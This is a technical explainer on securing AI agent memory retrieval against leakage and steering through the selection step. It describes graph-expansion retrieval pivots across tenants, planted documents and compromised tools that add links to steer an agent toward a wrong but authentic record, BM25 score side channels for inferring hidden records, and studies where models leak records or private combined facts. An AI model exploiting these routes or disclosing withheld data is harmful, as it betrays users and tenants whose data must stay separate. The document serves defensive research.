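# Defending Agent Memory Retrieval Against Leakage Through Selection

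## How agents choose which memories to retrieve, and how the choice can leak

An AI agent with long-term memory keeps a store of records that it writes and retrieves across tasks and sessions. A record may hold a message, a fact about a user, a tool's output or a note on how an earlier job went. For each new request, a retrieval step searches the store, ranks the records it finds and passes only the few best matches to the language model. This step is called *selection*, and the algorithm that performs it is the *selector*.

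Agents retrieve only some of their memories, partly for speed and partly because models answer better from a short, relevant text. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial memory service of the same name on conversation histories of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4o answered 60.2% of the questions correctly in about 29 seconds when it read the whole history, and 71.2% in under three seconds when it read only the roughly 1,600 tokens Zep selected. Models newer than those tested in the winter of 2024–25 may handle long inputs better, but a store that grows with every session will probably exceed what they can handle too.

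When an agent ranks memory records, it also compares records that never reach the prompt. A record the user isn't allowed to read can therefore push a useful one off the list, and an outsider with write access can change which trusted records rank highest. In both cases, the text that reaches the model looks entirely legitimate.

### From stored record to prompt

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a memory can enter an agent's store: a user asks the agent to remember something, the agent summarises a dialogue, the agent records something it observed (such as a web page), or another agent shares a memory with it. A person decides that something is worth keeping only in the first case. Someone who controls a web page may therefore get text into the store without talking to the agent.

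Indexing then prepares the record for search. In a flat store, this mostly means computing a numerical fingerprint of the text. *Graph memory*, which holds a knowledge graph of entities, records and the links between them, needs more work. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents HippoRAG 2, a research system that uses a language model to break each passage into triples such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello". The subject and object of each triple become nodes, and the relation becomes a link between them. The system also adds synonym links between phrases that are similar enough, and makes each passage a node linked to all the phrases in it.

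Graphiti, the open-source graph engine underneath Zep, stores each raw conversation message as an "episode", extracts the entities it mentions, and attaches facts to the links between entities, with the dates when each fact was true. It also checks whether a new entity is an existing one under another name, and if so, merges the two and updates the name and summary. When several people share a graph, one person's message can therefore change an entry that everyone else reads.

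The selector next applies a cut-off, usually by returning the *k* highest-ranked records, known as the *top-k*. A limit on length has much the same effect. Zep's current documentation, *Searching the Graph*, describes a one-call search that adds ranked results to a block of text until it reaches a character limit, 2,500 by default. The more space the higher-ranked results take up, the less remains for those ranked below them.

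The system then puts the selected facts and summaries in the prompt next to the user's request, and the model answers or acts on them.

### What the selectors compute

*Vector similarity* ranks records by how close their meaning is to the query's. An embedding model turns the query and each record into vectors (lists of numbers), and the selector ranks highest the records whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. A record's score depends only on that record and the query. Large stores usually run this search approximately, skipping most of the comparisons to save time.

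*Keyword ranking* scores a record higher when it shares words with the query. The standard method, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection, so adding other records can change a record's score.

Zep runs both searches and merges the lists by *reciprocal rank fusion*. For each record, the selector divides one by the record's position in each list and adds the two results. A record that ranks first in one list and fourth in the other scores 1.25, which puts it above a record that ranks second in both and scores 1.0. Because the score depends on position, a new record near the top of either list lowers the score of every record below it.

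*Expansion along graph links* starts from nodes that already look relevant and collects their neighbours. In Graphiti, the caller can name the starting nodes. Otherwise, Graphiti runs its other searches first and starts from their results, which Zep calls "land and expand". This brings in facts that share no words with the query but are close to the starting nodes in the graph.

*Personalized PageRank* ranks nodes by the shape of the whole graph around the query. It models a walker who starts at a node that matches the query, follows links at random, and occasionally jumps back to the start. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes a node's score as the long-run probability of finding the walker there. A node scores well if many short routes connect it to the start.

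HippoRAG 2 adds steps before and after this walk. It first matches the whole query against the stored triples and keeps the best five, and a language model then removes the irrelevant ones. The walk starts from the phrases in the remaining triples and from all the passages, which get a much lower weight. The passages with the highest scores after the walk go to the model that writes the answer. If the filter removes every triple, the system uses plain vector search instead.

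The paper illustrates the benefit with a question about which county Erik Hort's birthplace is part of. Vector search retrieved the passage about Hort, but also passages about Hertfordshire and Horton Park in Minnesota. HippoRAG 2 retrieved both the Hort passage and the one about Montebello, New York, because the birthplace triple led there. Across five question sets, its top five results included 78.2% of the needed passages, compared with 73.4% for the best embedding model in the comparison. The gain comes from using links to choose passages. But the walker's probabilities add up to one, so a link that raises the probability of one passage lowers that of others, and the link may do this without having any text of its own.

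Graphiti groups strongly connected entities, placing each new entity in the group that holds the largest share of its neighbours. A language model writes a *community summary* of each group, which the selector can return instead of single facts. A summary may combine records with different authors and permitted readers, so Lin and colleagues ask for a separate check on every entry that contributed to it before the system releases it.

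### Permission to read and trust in the writing

A *principal* is a user, agent, tool or process whose reads and writes the system can tell apart from those of others. Permissions attach to principals. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a claims officer may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. For her, 4471 is a *permitted record* and 4472 is a *hidden record*.

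The *provenance* of a record or link is its recorded origin, meaning who or what wrote it. A record or link is *trusted* if it came in through a channel whose source the system has authenticated. Permission and trust vary independently. For example, if a stranger emails the claims office, every officer may read the message, but nobody should treat it as office policy. A fraud investigator's file comes from an authenticated colleague, but our officer still isn't permitted to open it.

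Lin and colleagues' formal model separates admitting entries to memory from reading them. Each entry carries its source, the set of principals who may read it, a provenance record and a version number. The Write Authorization rule admits an entry only if its source passes authentication and the policy allows the write. The Principal-Scoped Retrieval rule lets a search return only entries that the requesting principal may read.

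Zep's *Context Graph overview* warns that provenance identifies the source of a fact but doesn't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct. The company's search documentation tells developers to apply authorisation before searching a shared graph. It also tells them to keep retrieved text out of the system message, the part of the prompt that carries the developer's instructions, because the text may come from end users or third parties.

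Links need trust labels too. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* that a link's label must depend on the channel that wrote the link, regardless of what it connects. If every link between two trusted entities were trusted, an untrusted writer could create a trusted link just by choosing trusted entities to connect.

### Three ways the choice can go wrong

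The most obvious failure is *over-retrieval*, as when claim 4472 ends up in the officer's prompt. Lin and colleagues report a case from the MemLeak study in which agents searched one pooled store and returned one simulated user's entries to another. Over-retrieval also includes retrieving records that the officer may read but that are irrelevant to the current request. For example, a lapsed policy is relevant to an audit of old decisions but would be bad guidance for new ones.

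In *disclosure through selection*, the officer receives only records she is permitted to see. She learns about the hidden ones from how they affect the results, which may involve the choice of records, their order, their scores or the search time. This can happen without an attacker having written anything, and even if the officer wasn't looking for hidden records.

*Steering through selection* works in the opposite direction, from an untrusted writer towards the agent. The writer adds entries that change which trusted records appear in the result, but never appear there themselves. The most awkward case is a *structural write*, which adds or changes links in a graph memory without adding readable text. Suppose a compromised tool links "water damage" to a settlement guideline from years ago. The graph walk now favours that guideline, so the agent quotes an authentic document, but the wrong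 one. Fei and colleagues call this structural influence and distinguish it from content influence, where the attacker's own text appears in the prompt or in the evidence behind the answer.

The obvious defence is to check who may read each selected record and who wrote it before it reaches the model. This can stop over-retrieval and an attacker's visible text. It never catches disclosure or steering, because in both cases every returned record is labelled accurately. Fei and colleagues point out that a provenance check can correctly mark a passage as authenticated while having no record of where the ranking came from.

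### The same result with the entries deleted

All three failures break the requirement that the result be the same as if the forbidden or untrusted entries had been deleted. Over-retrieval obviously breaks it, because deleting claim 4472 changes any result that contains it. Disclosure and steering break it even though every returned record looks fine.

The requirement is much older than agent memory. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security for shared computer systems in terms of *noninterference*: what one group of users does with certain commands has no effect on what another group sees. Their test is to delete every command the first group issued from the full command history, run the machine from the same starting state on both histories, and compare what the second group sees. If the outputs match for every possible history, the first group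 does not interfere with the second. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, named the deletion step "purge" and restated the condition as an equation between the two outputs.

Goguen and Meseguer illustrate noninterference with a file F that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete F do not interfere with a user, the system must always report to that user that F does not exist, whatever other people have done with it. An "access denied" message would reveal that F exists.

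For agent memory, write R(*q*, *p*, *M*) for the result when principal *p* puts query *q* to store *M*, and *M*ₚ for the store with only the records that *p* may see. The condition against disclosure is then

R(*q*, *p*, *M*) = R(*q*, *p*, *M*ₚ)

for every query. To get the condition against steering, replace *M*ₚ with the store minus all untrusted writes. For links in a graph memory this is *selection integrity*, the property that removing untrusted structure would not change the result.

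Principal-Scoped Retrieval, by contrast, requires only that every record in the result be permitted. A search that returns one permitted record and silently omits two others satisfies that rule. Rushby similarly criticized access-control models because it is easy to build a system that follows the policy as written but is obviously insecure.

Deletion, however, must also remove the later effects of whatever is deleted. Goguen and Meseguer do this by removing commands and running the machine again without them. Deleting claim 4472 from today's store is weaker, because if the claim once led the system to merge two entities or rewrite a summary, those changes remain. In a memory that keeps revising its own contents, *M*ₚ must be the store that the permitted writes alone would have produced, which is harder to build than a filtered list.

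The definition's inventors also stated its limits. It does not cover what people can infer from information they are allowed to have, and it covers only the outputs included in the model of the system. If that model leaves out response time, the equation can hold even when response times leak information. Some influence is also legitimate. Rushby's report deals largely with policies in which information may pass between two domains only through a trusted intermediary, such as an official who downgrades secret papers. A reviewer who approves a private memory for a shared store has a similar role, and a strict deletion test would have to allow for the influence of approved memories.

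### Filtering before and after ranking

The simplest violation of the requirement comes from doing two ordinary steps in the wrong order. *Post-filtering* ranks everything first and removes forbidden or untrusted records afterwards. *Pre-filtering* removes them before ranking. Suppose that *k* is 3 and that five records match the officer's query, in this order:

| Rank | Record | Post-filtering | Pre-filtering |
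|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, hidden | takes a place, then drops out | out before ranking |
| 2 | B, permitted | in the result | in the result |
| 3 | C, hidden | takes a place, then drops out | out before ranking |
| 4 | D, permitted | below the cut | in the result |
| 5 | E, permitted | below the cut | in the result |

Post-filtering returns one record and pre-filtering returns three. Under post-filtering, A and C take two of the three places and are then removed, leaving those places empty. If the answer to the officer's question is in D, the agent will not find it, and nothing in the prompt will indicate that D exists. This problem, called crowding out, makes the agent less useful even when nobody is spying.

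The short list also reveals that A and C exist. A single result could mean that only one record matches, but the officer can rule that out if she knows that three claims in her own queue fit the query, or if she repeats the search with *k* set to 5 and gets three records back. She can then infer that two records she is not allowed to see outranked D, and that they concern whatever she asked about. The deletion test also shows the leak. Removing A and C from the store changes the post-filtered result from B alone to B, D and E, but leaves the pre-filtered result unchanged.

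A common repair is to fetch more than *k* candidates before filtering. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of vector stores that take in documents continuously, gives the exact condition under which this fails. If the search fetches α times *k* candidates, the result has fewer than *k* records when the hidden share of the pool exceeds 1 − 1/α. Fetching six candidates for three places (α = 2) therefore fills all three as long as no more than half the pool is hidden. In the example, fetching five is just enough, and one more hidden record among the five would leave a place empty.

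The worst query is the one that matters, and average results are a poor guide to it because hidden records tend to cluster by subject. Even if only 5% of a store's records are hidden, almost all the top results on some topics, such as a pending dismissal, may be hidden. Over-fetching fails on those topics, which are also where a requester can infer the most from a short list. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* therefore tests hidden records that are spread at random, clustered by meaning, or placed with knowledge of the queries to create a worst case.

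Post-filtering, which fetches content first and checks permissions afterwards, remains popular because it is easy to add. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, cites a measurement by Namboothiri in which this method exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates it "insufficient alone", since the store has already returned the forbidden text and only one filter keeps that text from the model.

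The weakness of pre-filtering is that it usually relies on permission labels inside the search index, and the index may take a while to reflect a change. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* finds that a final check against the authoritative permission list reacts promptly to a revoked permission, whereas a filter inside the index depends on how fresh the store's reads are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses both, with the index filter first and the final check second, and puts the most sensitive records in a separate *namespace*, a part of the store that belongs to one authenticated account, project or tenant. The final check is then a backup that should rarely have anything to remove.

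With exact vector search, a post-filter that fetches enough candidates gives the same list as a pre-filter, because each record's score doesn't depend on the others. With a graph selector, hidden records can affect the scores of other records. If hidden record A links to D, the walk passes through A and raises D's score before the filter drops A, and D keeps its higher score. Fetching more candidates doesn't undo this. In a graph memory, pre-filtering has to remove the hidden records, their links and anything derived from them before the walk begins.

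## Retrieving records that should have stayed out

Over-retrieval is fairly easy to prevent in a flat store. If the officer may not read claim 4472, the system can leave it out of the search. Prevention is harder in a graph memory because it searches twice. It first looks for records that match the query, then follows links outward from them, and a permission filter on the first search doesn't automatically apply to the second.

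### From a permitted record to a forbidden one

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured what happens when only the first search has a filter. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved text, and a hybrid system combines vector search with a knowledge graph. Thornton's stores held documents, not an agent's memories, but the selection works much like Graphiti's "land and expand". Each store served several *tenants*, which are companies or departments that use the same system but should not see one another's data.

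Vector search first picks the ten passages closest to the query from those the user may read. The system then extracts names from these passages, finds the matching entity nodes in the graph, and collects up to 100 nodes within two links of them. Finally, it merges the passages and nodes into a single context of up to about 110 items for the model.

In Thornton's example, an engineer at Acme asks which infrastructure the program auth-service depends on. Vector search returns Acme's own engineering documents, which mention auth-service. The auth-service node links to CloudCorp, a supplier that several tenants use, and CloudCorp's node links to confidential incident reports belonging to another tenant, Umbrella Security. Those reports end up in the prompt, although the engineer asked an ordinary question and the vector search respected the tenant boundary.

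Every link on this route is accurate, but the system never checked whether the engineer may read what the route leads to. According to Thornton, the popular frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and Microsoft GraphRAG enforce permissions only during vector retrieval. The graph step can reach the whole graph, although the frameworks are built on the assumption that it works on the same filtered data.

### Why shared entities have no owner

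The CloudCorp node represents a company that many documents mention. The system builds the node by merging those mentions, so it's harder to say who owns it than who owns a document. Within one tenant, this merging is the purpose of the graph, because a question about a supplier can then lead to every relevant document. But merging across tenants connects stores that should be separate. Thornton's graph gives such nodes an empty tenant label, so a rule that compares the node's tenant with the user's must either allow every user or block every user.

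Links are easier to assign to owners than entities are. Fei and colleagues work out who owns each link in several graph memories. In HippoRAG 2, the writer of a passage owns the links between the passage and its entities, as well as the links between those entities. A synonym link belongs to the system that computed it, unless only one writer's records mention one of the two phrases. In Graphiti, a fact belongs to the people who spoke in the message it came from. Fei and colleagues need this ownership information to decide which links to trust, but a system could also use it to identify which links rest on documents that a given user may read.

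Security engineers have known the underlying problem since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had a licence to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler carried authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not keep them apart.

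A graph engine is in much the same position. It can read the whole graph because it serves every tenant, but it acts for a user who is allowed to read only part of it. An entity name in a permitted document plays the role that the file name played at Tymshare. The modern case is worse because Acme's engineer never mentions Umbrella or even CloudCorp, whereas the Tymshare user had to type the name of the billing file.

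Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler does not need to use its own licence. Similarly, a graph search would follow each link with the user's authority instead of the engine's.

### How often the second search crosses the boundary

Thornton's main measure is *Retrieval Pivot Risk*, the share of queries whose context contains at least one forbidden item. For a user *u* and a query *q* from the test set,

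RPR(*u*) = Pr[the context for *q* contains an item forbidden to *u*].

An item is forbidden if it belongs to another tenant or if its sensitivity exceeds the user's clearance. Risk is the same whether a query retrieves one forbidden item or twenty, so Thornton also counts the forbidden items per query. The study covers three collections: synthetic company documents, emails from the energy company Enron, and annual reports from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database.

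| Collection | Tenants | Risk, vector search only | Risk with graph expansion | Forbidden items per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic documents | 4 organisations | 0 | 0.954 | 16.0 |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 5 departments | 0 | 0.695 | 7.1 |
| 887 sections of annual reports | 4 industries | 0 | 0.085 | 0.4 |

Nobody had planted anything in these stores. In the synthetic collection, 334 of 350 ordinary questions, such as a request to summarise a supplier contract, brought in forbidden material. Thornton also wrote 150 questions that deliberately mentioned shared entities or targeted another tenant's subjects. These leaked about as often (94.7%) and brought in slightly more forbidden items, 19.4 on average.

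Planted documents added little to that leak. Thornton tried four ways of placing between 9 and 20 passages in the store to draw the expansion towards sensitive records. All ten test queries leaked under each method, with the same average of about 20.5 forbidden items. The existing links had already brought the leak close to the cap set by the 100-node limit.

Removing the obvious shared names wouldn't close the route either. Thornton had put 40 shared entities into the synthetic documents, including suppliers, staff and compliance standards. Shared employees were the most common recognisable cause of leaks, appearing on the route in 31% of the ordinary queries that leaked. But 52% of those queries had none of the 40 on the route. They connected through things like dates, sums of money and generic terms, which the name-extraction software had also turned into nodes. When Thornton rebuilt the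 collection without any deliberately shared entities, the risk on adversarial queries was still 0.93.

A better embedding model raised the risk on ordinary queries from 0.954 to 0.994. Thornton attributes this to the model finding more relevant starting passages, which mention more entities for the expansion to start from.

These rates measure how often retrieval crosses a boundary, and are a weaker measure of harm. The Enron test labels 92% of the emails as public, but counts any email from another department as forbidden. The annual reports are all published, and industries stand in for tenants. The highest rate comes from the collection that Thornton built with cross-references in it. The rate jumps from zero to well above zero in all three collections, but these results don't justify expecting 95% of queries to leak in a real company.

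Thornton attributes the differences between the collections to how densely entities connect the tenants. That is plausible, but three collections that differ in many other ways can't establish it. Within the synthetic collection, increasing the number of deliberately shared entities from 0 to 40 hardly changed the share of queries that leaked, but it raised the average number of forbidden items from 21.5 to 34.5.

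Every leak occurred exactly two links from the starting passage, on a route from passage to entity to passage, so expanding by a single link leaked nothing. Thornton expects this in any graph that connects passages only through the entities they mention. Graphs with more links between entities may leak at greater distances.

Some of this material also reaches the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.32 on the synthetic collection, 0.13 on Enron and 0.04 on the annual reports, on a measure of how much leaked entities appear in the model's text. Letting the model decide what to withhold is a poor substitute for a permission check. In *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, Qwen3-8B leaked 94–98% of the records it should have withheld, whether or not it knew who was asking.

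### Checking every node the expansion reaches

Thornton's main defence applies the permission rule again to each node that the expansion returns:

auth(*u*, *v*) = (tenant of *v* = tenant of *u*) and (sensitivity of *v* ≤ clearance of *u*).

With this check, called per-hop authorization, the measured risk fell to zero in all three collections and in all the planted-document tests. The check added less than a millisecond. The median query took 26.7 milliseconds without it and 26.5 with it.

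The check shrank the context from 110 items to about 56 on ordinary queries in the synthetic collection. Only 16 of the missing items were forbidden documents, and the other 38 or so were entity nodes. Entity nodes have an empty tenant label, which never matches the user's tenant, so the check removes all of them, including suppliers that Acme's own documents discuss. The model still gets far more than the ten passages that vector search alone would supply, but it loses the entities' names, types and relations. Thornton had no relevance labels for the synthetic documents and counted permitted items instead, so the results don't show how much worse the answers became.

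The check also depends on accurate labels. Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of nodes and still found no leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites the same work as evidence that such defences remain vulnerable when 5–10% of labels are wrong, which contradicts Thornton's own results. But the absence of leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test left the tenant labels intact, and the check relies mostly on those. If an Umbrella report carried Acme's label by mistake, the rule would let Acme's engineer retrieve it.

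Thornton sketches a finer-grained scheme that would keep the useful entities. Each entity would store the set of tenants whose documents mention it. The expansion could pass through CloudCorp if Acme is in that set, and the system would check each document it reaches against the user's tenant and clearance. Nobody has tested this scheme yet, and somebody would have to update the sets as documents are added and removed.

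The scheme could also leak data without raising Thornton's measure of risk. In the unprotected system, an entity node enters the prompt as its name, type and top three relations, some of which may come from another tenant's documents. Thornton's metric doesn't count ownerless nodes as cross-tenant items, so a relation supported only by Umbrella's reports could appear in Acme's prompt while the measured risk stayed at zero. The simple check avoids this by deleting all entities, but the finer scheme would restore them.

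Relations are also worth protecting. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to get several systems to reveal what they had retrieved. On Enron emails, with the model Qwen-Turbo, Microsoft's GraphRAG leaked 73.6% of the retrieved entities and 74.0% of the retrieved relations, compared with 10.2% and 6.3% for plain retrieval. The graph systems repeated little of the original text, so a test that searches answers for copied passages would have missed most of the leak. A finer permission scheme would therefore need to check each relation against the documents it came from, perhaps using owners like those Fei and colleagues assign.

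### Filtering after the expansion or during it

Thornton's implementation of "per-hop authorization" lets the expansion run without restriction and filters the nodes afterwards. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as checking permission before each step, which is what the name suggests. The alternative is pruning, which does not expand beyond a forbidden node. Thornton chose the filter because it is simpler to build, and says the two methods are equally secure because both bring the risk to zero.

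They are identical by that measure, since it covers only forbidden items in the final context. The deletion test also covers which permitted items survive. Thornton did not run that test, but the published design suggests that the filter would fail it. The database query sorts the nodes by distance and keeps at most 100 before the program checks permissions. Forbidden documents can therefore crowd out permitted ones, as they do in a post-filtered list.

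In the synthetic collection, the unprotected context averaged the full 110 items, of which 16 were forbidden documents. If those documents didn't exist, up to 16 other nodes could take their places, perhaps including documents that Acme's engineer may read and would find useful. The effect is probably smaller in the other two collections. Their contexts averaged 45 and 39 items, which suggests that the expansion often ran out of nodes before it reached the limit.

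The limit strongly affects what leaks. When Thornton varied it without any permission check, a limit of 25 nodes produced no leaks, 50 produced a risk of about 0.66, and 100 about 0.93. A low limit doesn't replace the check, because it works only when nearer nodes fill it before the expansion reaches other tenants' documents. In a sparser part of a graph, 25 nodes might be enough to reach them.

Hidden records can also change scores. Danig (2026), in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems*, proposes a graph memory that gives less weight to entities with many links, since a word like "customer" leads almost everywhere. The weight of an entity with *d* links is

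φ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + α(*d* − 1)²).

With α = 0.5, an entity with three links has a weight of 0.33. Suppose two more links lead to hidden records. If the system counts them, *d* is five and the weight drops to 0.11, so this factor falls by two thirds for every permitted record reached through that entity. Danig's design therefore checks permission before any scoring and counts links only in the part of the graph that the requester may see. No measurements support the design so far.

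Pruning could not simply replace filtering after the search, however. Under Thornton's rule, an entity without an owner fails the permission check, so an expansion that stopped at every failed node would stop at the first entity and hardly ever reach another document, even one of Acme's own. The 56 items survive because the search can pass through CloudCorp before the filter deletes it. Pruning becomes practical only with something like the finer scheme, in which the system records whose documents mention each entity. The system should then count only permitted nodes toward the node limit.

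Other work also supports checking permissions early. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports a study by Budigi and Sirigiri in which permission rules inside the database engine cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for teams of agents, filters records by permission before ranking them by relevance and trust. Without that filter, the system scored higher on usefulness but allowed every unauthorised read observed in the tests. The overall scores for usefulness and leakage did not show this failure, so a developer who relied on them alone might have removed the filter.

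### Records that are harmless one at a time

Even a perfect permission check judges one record at a time, so it can miss a secret that is spread across several. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the program code for the booking. Later, the user comes across a public directory entry that says the code stands for a counselling program at a certain clinic. Together, the three records show that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. The agent may reveal this even when the user only asks for a packing list for the next appointment.

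The user is allowed to see all three records, so each one passes a check on the user's permissions. The risk arises when the answer goes to someone else. In one test case, the agent has to write to a letting desk to change a payment date, and could reveal in passing that the tenant is repaying rent arrears. Deleting forbidden records would not prevent this, because none of the three is forbidden. Noninterference does not cover this kind of inference from permitted information.

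To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues built MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 synthetic cases. Each case has a history of four or five sessions, a later ordinary task, and a protected fact that links a person to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. The task never requires the protected fact. A case was included only if none of three models could connect the person with the service from any single session, and at least two could recover the complete fact from the whole history.

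Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order and retrieved at most five records for the task. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the answers for all six systems, with a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. It answered each case three times, and a case counted as disclosed if at least two answers stated the complete fact. In a second condition, the model received everything in the memory store, which shows what retrieval was leaving out.

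| Memory system | Cases disclosed, retrieved records | Cases disclosed, whole store |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| LangMem | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 17.7% |

When the model was given the original conversations instead of a memory system, it disclosed information in 22.9% of cases. With no history, it disclosed none. Smaller and larger models from three families, including some that reasoned before answering, disclosed information from retrieved records in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases.

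All six systems disclosed less when they retrieved only a few records, but this hardly counts as protection, because part of the drop comes from retrieval missing some of the necessary facts. Mem0's store contained the service, the place and the date in 99.7% of trials, while its retrieved records contained all three in only 64.8%. A better retriever might well disclose more.

Retrieval also changes which secrets leak. A-Mem disclosed 40 cases from retrieved records and 43 from the whole store, but 18 cases leaked only from the retrieved records and 21 only from the whole store. Of the 40 cases that leaked from retrieved records, 15 did not leak when the model read the original conversations. Selecting a few records, or rewriting them for storage, can apparently make a connection easier to state than it was in the full text.

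Disclosure depends on the connections between records as well as their contents. Yang and colleagues replaced shared names and identifiers with a different label in each clause, making it harder to tell that the records concerned the same person. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A filter that scans for sensitive values would have found the same values before and after the relabeling.

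None of the obvious fixes is satisfactory. With A-Mem, a stronger privacy instruction reduced disclosure only slightly, from 13.9% to 13.2%. Retrieving one record instead of five eliminated disclosure but lowered task completion from 20.1% to 13.2%. Masking personal values also eliminated disclosure, but the model completed only 5.2% of tasks. Removing the shared names and identifiers cut disclosure to 5.6% with little change in completion, but the model declined all or part of the request about twice as often. These drawbacks are hard to judge precisely because the model completed 12.8% of the tasks with no history, which leaves little room to detect any benefit from memory. The cases are also synthetic, and other models graded the answers.

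Yang and colleagues conclude that memory systems should control which records they bring together. This is difficult because a rule about combinations may not define a single permitted store. Suppose that an answer may draw on any two of the date, the code and the directory entry, but not on all three. Each pair is then acceptable, and there is no single largest store *M*ₚ to search. A pre-filter has to leave out one of the three records, and the best one to leave out depends on the task. For example, a packing list may need the date, while a question about the booking may need the code.

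The rule would also have to account for earlier answers. An agent that uses *a* and *b* on Monday and *c* on Tuesday follows the rule both times, but someone who receives both answers has all three pieces. *Ctrl-G* (2026), a method for limiting what a knowledge graph exposes to a remote model, has the same problem, since limiting the evidence in each call does not limit what successive calls reveal together.

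## What rankings and response times reveal about hidden records

Disclosure through selection leaks information about hidden records through the scores, order or timing of permitted ones. A reviewer can't find this leak by searching the prompt for forbidden text, as they could with over-retrieval.

### How a hidden record lowers a visible score

Keyword ranking shows the effect most clearly. BM25 favours rare words through a weight called the *inverse document frequency*. In the related search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the weight of a word *t* in a store of *N* records is

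idf(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)),

where *n* is the number of records that contain the word.

Suppose the claims office has 1,000 records, and only one of them, a claim in our officer's queue, contains the name Hargreaves. Then *n* is 1 and the weight is ln(1 + 999.5/1.5) = 6.50. Now suppose that a second record, a fraud file she may not open, also contains the name. Then *n* is 2 and the weight is ln(1 + 998.5/2.5) = 5.99. BM25 multiplies this weight by a factor that depends on how often the word occurs in a record and how long the record is. If that factor stays the same, the score of the claim in her queue drops by about 8%.

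The fraud file never appears in the result, but the officer may still be able to tell that somebody else's record mentions Hargreaves. If she knows what score a word found only in her own claim would get, she can see that the score for "Hargreaves" is lower and infer that another record contains it. According to Elastic's *Security limitations*, Elasticsearch ignores a user's access rule when it computes scores, so a restricted user can count the hidden documents that contain a given term.

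The drop can also change the order of the results when a search has more than one word. In a search for "Hargreaves subsidence", a record that mentions only Hargreaves may fall behind one that mentions only subsidence. The order doesn't change in a one-word search, because the new weight applies equally to every match.

### From shared file search to GitHub

Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, described this problem for multi-user computers. Giving each user a separate index meant indexing the same file many times, which a single shared index with post-filtering avoided. They called a result inconsistent with the user's view if any aspect of it, including the order, depended on files the user could not read, which is essentially the deletion test.

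Büttcher and Clarke showed that a user who could create files and see scores could work out exactly how many files on the whole system contained a word. Even with the scores hidden, a user allowed to create 2,000 files could use the order of results to narrow the count for a word found in 11,000 files to between 10,990 and 11,111. They gave the example of an industrial spy who tracks counts for the names of chemical compounds to learn which ones a company's secret process uses. If the search also accepts exact phrases, the spy can start from a known phrase, test possible next words, and slowly recover a file's text. Büttcher and Clarke suspected that Apple's Spotlight search had this weakness, but did not know its ranking formula.

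The researchers' own search engine, Wumpus, removes unreadable files from each word's list of occurrences before ranking, and computes all counts from what is left. When the user could read all 528,155 files in a collection, this took 54% longer than filtering after ranking, or 74% longer if the lists were already in memory. When the user could read 10% of the files, it was 18% to 36% faster than filtering after ranking, because Wumpus had fewer files to rank. A further optimisation removed nearly all the extra time.

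In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), Wang, Grubbs and colleagues tested whether the leak was usable in commercial services. They first set up Elasticsearch with two tenants, Alice and Bob. When Bob stored a document that shared a rare word with Alice's, the score of Alice's document fell. It returned to its old value when they deleted Bob's documents. The same thing happened when they put the tenant filter in the search query itself. A permission filter can therefore keep every hidden record out of the ranking and still fail the deletion test, because the engine counts the hidden records' words anyway.

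MySQL and five hosted search services had the same leak. PostgreSQL, Couchbase and three other systems did not, apparently because they kept separate indexes for different tenants.

Live services were harder to test because their ranking formulas were secret, scores shifted as other people added files, and the services split their documents among many separately indexed *shards*. On GitHub, Wang and colleagues spent 104 hours getting a document of their own onto each of 191 shards. They then planted 50 random words in the files of a simulated victim. In 50 trials, they detected all the planted words and raised no false alarms on 50 control words. Their estimates of how many files contained a word, for counts of up to 1,000, were off by about two files on average. GitHub's limit of 5,000 searches an hour would have allowed about 120,000 guesses a day from one account.

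This method could only confirm a guess. Short guesses were useless because other people's files already contained nearly every random string of four or five characters. For strings of nine or more characters, the false-alarm rate was below 0.5%. Long secret keys were safe because nobody could guess them. The method mainly exposed strings such as phone numbers, account numbers and moderately strong passwords, which seldom appear in other people's files but have few enough possible values to try.

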